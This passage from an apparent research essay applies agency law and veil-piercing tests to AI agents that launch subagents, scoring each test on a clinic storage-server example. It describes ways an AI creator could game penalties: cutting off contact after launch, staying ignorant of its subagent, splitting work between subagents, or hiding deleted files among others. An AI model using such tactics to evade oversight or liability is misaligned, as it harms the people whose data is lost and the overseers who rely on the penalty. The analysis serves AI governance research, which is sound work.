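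Kolt discusses AI subagents more directly. AutoGPT, an early AI agent, could already create other agents to help with its tasks. The rules on appointing subagents might tell us when an AI may do this, but they leave much open, including whether a subagent must report only to the AI that launched it or also to the human at the top, who may know much less about what it is doing. An AI might also recruit people, as when researchers testing GPT-4 used it to recruit a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA. Kolt concludes that agency law helps us understand such cases but is unlikely to resolve them fully.

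His doubts go beyond subagents. Principals usually control human agents with pay, supervision and penalties. An AI agent doesn't by default care about money or prison, and it may work too fast for people to supervise. Other AI agents could monitor it, but they could fail in the same ways. Incentives also address disloyalty, but AI agents often do harm because they are not competent at an unfamiliar task. Building an AI that cared about its own money would make fines effective, but it would also create the conflicts of interest that agency law exists to limit. This is a serious objection to the direct sanctions on AI agents that Arbel and colleagues want, at least for agents that also work for someone else.

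Kolt would therefore allocate liability among the people and companies according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. Relevant evidence includes who had seen the safety test results and who could have changed the agent's design. On the storage server, the creator's developer could have trained it to build only cleaners that ask, and the clinic could have restricted its permission to delete. If the developer's tests had shown that the creator tended to build careless cleaners, and the clinic never saw the results, most of the liability should fall on the developer.

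This approach considers what each party could have done at the design stage, so it doesn't reward anyone for losing touch with a delegate after launch. But its two criteria can conflict. A small firm might modify the creator so that it stops building careful cleaners, then turn out to have no money. Making the original developer pay would compensate the patients but do little to deter the next small firm.

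## The legal tests written as formal conditions

No court, statute or earlier paper states the legal tests using the formulas below, and a lawyer could reasonably translate the tests into different formulas.

| Condition (legal test) | What it asks | Formal condition | Data needed | How to game it |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Later control (domination) | Could the creator still command the delegate? | Expected harm varies with what the creator does after launch | How the delegate responds to orders | Cut off contact at launch |
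| Design control (negligent selection) | Could the creator have built something safer? | Expected harm varies across the designs it could have chosen | The available designs and a forecast for each | Never develop a safer design |
| Participation (Bestfoods) | Did the creator direct the harmful process itself? | Its directions cause more harm than standard ones would | Instructions and settings | Set only goals and deadlines |
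| Purpose (wrongful use) | Did the creator build the delegate for the harm? | With the harm cut out, another design does at least as well | The creator's reward, or reruns of its choice | Don't find out what the delegate will do |
| Evasion (Prest) | Did the creator escape a charge by delegating? | With the harm charged to it, another design does better | The creator's reward and the size of the charge | Pick delegates that would be worth building anyway |
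| Endowment (thin capital) | Could the delegate stop or repair the harm? | Expected harm exceeds what its safeguards and resources can undo | Forecasts, backups and funds | Add a token safeguard |
| Group version (enterprise liability) | Did several delegates work as one? | One penalty covers the harm of all members together | A record of who belongs to the group | Work through outsiders |

The formulas use three quantities. *H*(*d*, *a*) is the expected harm if the creator builds design *d* and takes actions *a* after launch. *U*(*d*) is the number of points the creator earns from design *d* under the existing rules. *p* is the penalty for one unit of harm, which is 0.1 point per needed record on the storage server.

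### The six conditions

Later control keeps the design fixed and varies the creator's actions after launch:

later control = max over *a* of *H*(*d*, *a*) − min over *a* of *H*(*d*, *a*)

This measures power rather than fault, so a careful cleaner that obeys orders can score as high as a careless one, because its creator could tell it to stop asking.

Design control keeps the later actions fixed and varies the design:

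design control = max over *d* of *H*(*d*, *a*) − min over *d* of *H*(*d*, *a*)

This is also a power, so it is the same whichever cleaner the creator builds. To judge the choice itself, we need the avoidable harm, which is the expected harm of the chosen design minus that of the safest one available. This excludes harm that no design could have prevented. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, six people are about to die, and pulling a lever would give one of them an 80% chance of survival but wouldn't help the other five. Someone who doesn't pull the lever isn't to blame for those five deaths. Similarly, if a failing disk will destroy 30 of the 40 records whatever the creator builds, design control is 10.

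As with blameworthiness, the forecast should be the one that an ordinary test would have given, even if the creator never ran it.

The result also depends on which designs we compare. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner face a similar problem with actions. In one of their cases, a man can save two people and ruin his new shoes, or save one person and keep the shoes clean. He saves one. If we compare this only with doing nothing, protecting the shoes doesn't count as one of his intentions. It does if we also include saving both people, which society would expect of him. For the same reason, the list of designs should include any that a careful builder would have considered, even if this creator never did.

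Participation compares the creator's directions with standard ones:

participation = *H*(creator's directions) − *H*(standard directions)

Directions are the instructions and settings that determine how the harmful process runs, such as whether the cleaner asks before deleting. A budget or deadline doesn't count. The Bestfoods opinion on FindLaw quotes a 1929 description of wrongs traceable to a parent "through the conduit of its own personnel and management". A creator has no personnel, so the conduit is the code and orders it wrote. The formula also counts directions given before launch. A creator that uses a ready-made careless cleaner without changing its settings scores zero for participation, but its design control is still 40 if the careful cleaner was also available.

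For purpose, let *U*₀(*d*) be the creator's points if we cut out the harm and leave everything else alone. The condition holds if some other available design *d*′ then does at least as well:

*U*₀(*d*′) ≥ *U*₀(*d*)

Ward and colleagues do the reverse and guarantee the outcome whatever the agent chooses. In one of their trials, GPT-4 had to make a user say "banana". It stopped steering the conversation once the user said it, but carried on if the user said "apple". The two methods give the same answer as long as the harm is worth the same number of points under every design. Removing the harm is easier to test than guaranteeing it, because an investigator can install backups but shouldn't destroy anyone's records.

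Evasion leaves the harm in place and charges the creator for it. The condition holds if another design would then have done better:

*U*(*d*′) − *p* × *H*(*d*′) > *U*(*d*) − *p* × *H*(*d*)

We can test this condition on the English cases. Lipman would have had no reason to transfer his property to his company if the buyers' rights had bound the company too, so the condition holds. Prest had other reasons for using companies, and would probably have used them even if his wife's claim could reach the properties, so the condition fails. Both results match the UK Supreme Court's conclusions.

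The formal condition and the legal principle give different results in the business rates case. The condition clearly holds, because the property companies leased empty buildings to new companies with no assets only to avoid the tax. But according to the press summary of the UK Supreme Court's *Hurstwood Properties (A) Ltd and others v Rossendale Borough Council and another* (2021), there was no existing duty to evade, because liability for rates arises day by day. The property companies still owed the tax that had built up before the lease, and the tax for later days was not yet due. Many side-effect penalties also arise step by step. An agent that launches a delegate before the harmful step would escape the legal principle in the same way, so a designer has good reason to prefer the broader formal condition.

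Endowment compares the harm to expect if nothing intervenes, *L*(*d*), with the amount that the delegate's safeguards and resources can prevent or repair, *M*(*d*):

endowment shortfall = max(0, *L*(*d*) − *M*(*d*))

The careful cleaner owns nothing but has no shortfall, because it prevents the loss by asking. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes a Roman rule that combined endowment with something like participation. A slave could manage a fund, called a peculium, and do business with it. The master was fully liable for business he directly ordered, but otherwise only up to the value of the fund.

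For serious harm, however, *L* should be the loss in a bad case, not the average loss. A 1% chance of losing 4,000 records is an expected loss of 40, so if *L* were the average, a backup that can restore 40 records would remove the shortfall. But if the loss happened, 3,960 records would still be gone.

### Scoring the storage server

Suppose the creator wrote the careless cleaner's procedure, expected it to lose 40 records, and can't give the cleaner orders after launch. Later control is then 0, and design control is 40 because the careful cleaner would have lost nothing. The creator took part in the deletion by leaving out the step in which the cleaner asks first.

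The purpose condition fails because the careless cleaner would still earn 10 points and the careful one 8 if backups saved the records. The evasion condition holds because a penalty of 0.1 point for each of the 40 lost records would lower the careless cleaner's score to 6, below the careful one's 8. This result depends on the size of the penalty. At 0.04 point per record, the careless cleaner would still earn 8.4 points, so the creator would have built it anyway and the evasion condition would fail, even though the same 40 records would be lost.

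We can now change one fact at a time:

| Condition | Original facts | Creator keeps command | Deletion is the means | Two sister cleaners |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Later control (records) | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Design control (records) | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Participation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Purpose | No | No | Yes | No |
| Evasion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Endowment shortfall (records) | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
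| Group penalty (points) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A creator that keeps command can stop the cleaner before it deletes anything, but it then earns no points. That raises later control to 40. It doesn't affect evasion, because a creator that had to pay for the loss would still do best with the careful cleaner.

In the case where deletion is the means, the creator faces an inspection. If there were backups, the inspectors could read the records, and the careless cleaner would earn only 8 points, the same as the careful one. The purpose condition therefore holds.

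The last column scores the two sisters as a pair. Scoring them separately gives answers that depend on how they share the work. This table shows how many records would survive if the creator replaced careless sisters with careful ones:

| How the sisters share the work | Replace only the first | Replace only the second | Replace both |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Each cleans half the server | 20 | 20 | 40 |
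| One marks files, the other deletes them | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Both clean the whole server | 0 | 0 | 40 |

Adding the separate scores gives 40, 80 or 0 records for the same loss. A creator scored separately for each cleaner would therefore build two that duplicate each other's work. The group version gives 40 every time, and it doesn't need the Miners factors of shared ownership and management here because one creator built both cleaners.

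### Earlier formulas for control

Researchers have computed control over companies for years, mostly from share registers. *COVID-19 and Company Knowledge Graphs* (2020) uses a recursive rule in which a person controls a company if they own more than 50% of it directly, or if their shares and those of companies they control add up to more than 50%. In its example, someone owns 30% of a company directly and 80% of a second company, which owns another 31% of the first, so they control 61% of the first company's shares. The same idea could apply to subagents. If a subagent acts whenever two of its three supervisors approve, a creator that controls two of the supervisors also controls the subagent.

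Another method multiplies the ownership shares along the chain. Under the Grandfather Rule, which helps determine a company's nationality, a company that owns 60% of a second company, which owns 30% of a third, controls 18% of the third. *De Facto Control* (2017) objects that control down a chain can't be divided into fractions. It proposes identifying who controls each company in turn and treating that control as complete. This objection is stronger for delegation, because a creator can easily add links. If each of ten links passed on 90% of the creator's responsibility, only 35% would remain at the end.

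Share registers also leave things out. *The network of global corporate control* (2011) notes that formulas usually give a majority shareholder full control, and proposes a method that avoids overestimating control in large networks. *Backbone of complex networks of corporations* (2009) points out that shareholders form voting blocks, so someone with a small stake can have a lot of control. Launch records have a similar gap, as in the July 2026 attack.

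The accounting rules for deciding which companies belong in a parent's accounts are broader. *Appendix B*, guidance from Australia's accounting standards board (AASB), tells investors to consider a company's purpose and design to work out which activities matter, who can currently direct them and who receives the returns. The storage-server creator receives the returns but can't currently direct anything, so it would pass only half of such a test. According to the text on Better Regulation, some respondents worried while the international standard was being drafted that companies could disguise power and divide it until nobody seemed to have any.

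*Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (Sun, 2026) deals with AI delegates and scores each handover from 0 to 1 by the share of decision authority it transfers. An agent's responsibility is the authority it received minus what it passed on. If the first agent hands over 0.8 of its authority and its delegate passes on 0.5 of that, each of the two delegates is responsible for 0.4. By this formula, the delegates' shares add up to the first handover, here 0.8, and not to 1 as Sun states. The missing 0.2 presumably belongs to the agent that started the chain. If that agent hands over everything, its share is zero. Sun's measure is thus a form of later control, and it excuses a creator that cut off contact. Sun has planned experiments but reports no results yet.

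Mukherjee and Chang come closer to the six conditions. In their example, a user asks an AI called CreatorBot for a market report, and it builds a group of ScraperBots that copy protected data on a large scale. They would use an AI's pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for care. These proxies correspond roughly to purpose, the forecast and endowment. They then place the proxies in a causal graph to divide culpability among the people and companies involved. But courts would apply this method after the harm, and judges would decide how to weigh the proxies. CreatorBot would have no figure to compare with its reward when deciding what to build.

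### What each condition rewards on its own

The weaknesses become clearer if we make one condition the whole penalty. Suppose each cleaner comes in a version that obeys later orders and a version that takes none, and that orders could make either obedient version spare or delete all 40 records. At 0.1 point per record, the creator earns:

| Cleaner | No penalty | Penalty on later control | Penalty on purpose | Group penalty |
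| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Careful, obeys orders | 8 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Careful, takes no orders | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Careless, obeys orders | 10 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Careless, takes no orders | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 |

A penalty on later control makes the worst cleaner the best choice for the creator because, as Armstrong found, an agent can lower its penalty by giving up control. A penalty on the creator's purpose has no effect, because the creator wanted speed. A creator facing an inspection could avoid a penalty on knowledge by not finding out what its subagent will do.

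The penalty has to be for avoidable harm, measured over a list of designs that the creator can't shorten. Design control is 40 for both cleaners, so a penalty on design control itself would take 4 points from each and leave the careless one ahead. A creator could also reduce its design control to zero by having only careless designs to choose from.

Counting every lost record, whoever deletes it, avoids these problems but gives the creator an incentive to interfere with others. If a clerk is about to delete ten records, the creator can reduce its penalty by 1 point by locking the clerk out, even though the clerk may be carrying out a patient's request rather than making a mistake. The group penalty ignores the clerk's deletions because the clerk isn't a member of the group.

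### A combined rule

It makes more sense to give the conditions different roles, depending on whether we want a penalty or a measure of responsibility, than to combine them in a checklist. If a checklist required every condition, the creator could escape the penalty by failing whichever was easiest to fail, usually later control. If it required only one, the creator of the careful cleaner would be penalized too, because it also had design control. Adding up the scores doesn't solve this, and Barnard and Oh's finding that interactions matter more than single factors suggests that courts don't simply add them up either.

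For a penalty, the designer needs little more than the group version:

penalty = *p* × (harm with the group as it is − harm with the whole group idle from the start)

The designer charges the forecast amount at launch and adjusts it as events occur. A creator that can still stop its cleaner after ten deletions then gets back 3 of its 4 points. The penalty needs no separate calculation of design control, because the creator already compares the designs when it sees that 8 is more than 6. The penalty can also ignore purpose, because counting it would only reward ignorance. The evasion test adds nothing once the harm is charged. The endowment test works best as a condition of launch, such as requiring a working backup and a stop button that people outside the group can use.

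A responsibility measure judges a choice already made, so it needs to measure the avoidable harm. This is the difference between what happened and the best result the creator could reasonably have achieved by choosing another design or acting differently after launch. Purpose and evasion can justify an extra sanction. If the delegate can't repair the loss, the claim passes to the creator's owner. A creator that directed the deletion is responsible for it as a participant, whether or not the cleaner belonged to its group.

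The penalty and the responsibility measure give different results when some harm is unavoidable. Suppose even the careful cleaner loses five records. The penalty deducts 0.5 point from its creator's score, so the creator has to consider whether emptying the server is worth losing five records. The responsibility measure deducts nothing, because the creator had no better option except leaving the job undone. The creator of the careless cleaner is responsible for 35 of the 40 records it lost. Someone may still have to compensate the patients for the other five, but that would be strict liability, not a judgment about the creator.

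They also differ in how large the sanction should be. The English evasion principle removes only the advantage gained, which would be 2 points on the storage server. If investigators trace only half of such losses, a creator that builds the careless cleaner expects to lose 1 point and still comes out ahead. To deter it, the sanction would have to exceed 4 points.

The main argument for the combined rule is that the creator can't easily evade it. Cutting off contact or splitting the work between sisters doesn't help, and neither does ignorance, provided the forecast comes from a test that the creator doesn't control. But the rule also has serious weaknesses. The creator may know of safer designs that the designer has never heard of, and it has no reason to mention them. It might also persuade the clerk to do the deleting. Finally, the group can't safely include people.

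Another weakness is that the rule counts harm but not power. Armstrong's robot stands next to the red button but never presses it, so its expected harm and the penalty are both zero. The stop button offers some protection, but only against a subagent that can't disable it. A designer more worried about what a subagent might become able to do than about what it will probably do would need a separate penalty on power, which brings its own difficulties.

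### When an agent optimises against a legal standard

The business rates case also shows that a formula can't settle how a court will interpret its terms. The tax falls on the owner of an empty building, whom the statute defines as the person entitled to possession. Read literally, that definition covered the new companies, because their leases were genuine. The plan was to then dissolve the companies or put them into liquidation, so that nobody would pay. The councils lost on veil piercing, but the UK Supreme Court unanimously let their claims proceed on another ground. It interpreted the definition as requiring a real ability to occupy the building or put someone else in it, which the scheme had deliberately denied the new companies.

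The court could therefore adjust the definition after seeing the scheme, and apply the new definition to the people who had devised the scheme. A designer can also correct a penalty formula after discovering a loophole, but by then the agent has collected its points and training may have reinforced what it did. Suppose the penalty counts only deleted records. A cleaner that gave all 40 files meaningless names and mixed them in with millions of others would incur no penalty, although a judge could easily find that the clinic had lost its records.

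Vague legal tests keep company owners cautious, but they would work less well on an agent. An agent that can't predict the penalty may avoid building even harmless subagents, or may treat the penalty as zero. A formula is therefore still the better basis for the penalty.

A designer might instead train a model on judges' decisions and use its output as the penalty. This could capture interactions that a short formula misses. On the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Barnard and Oh estimate that their model classifies about 92% of opinions correctly when it uses Claude Opus 4.5. But their model classifies what a judge wrote after hearing the case, whereas a penalty has to work from the facts before anyone has argued about them. An error rate that is acceptable for research could also be far too high against an agent that searches for errors. If 8% of harmful arrangements wrongly escaped the penalty, an agent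 that checked 50 unrelated ones would have a 98% chance of finding at least one that did.

People could keep some of the court's flexibility by using the formula before launch and reviewing the results afterwards. The reviewers could apply an open standard and add a charge for anything the formula missed, such as the buried files. They would still lack accepted norms for how an AI should supervise its subagents, and the creator might learn to write records that satisfy reviewers. If the creator no longer exists by the time of the review, the extra charge can influence only later creators, through their training.
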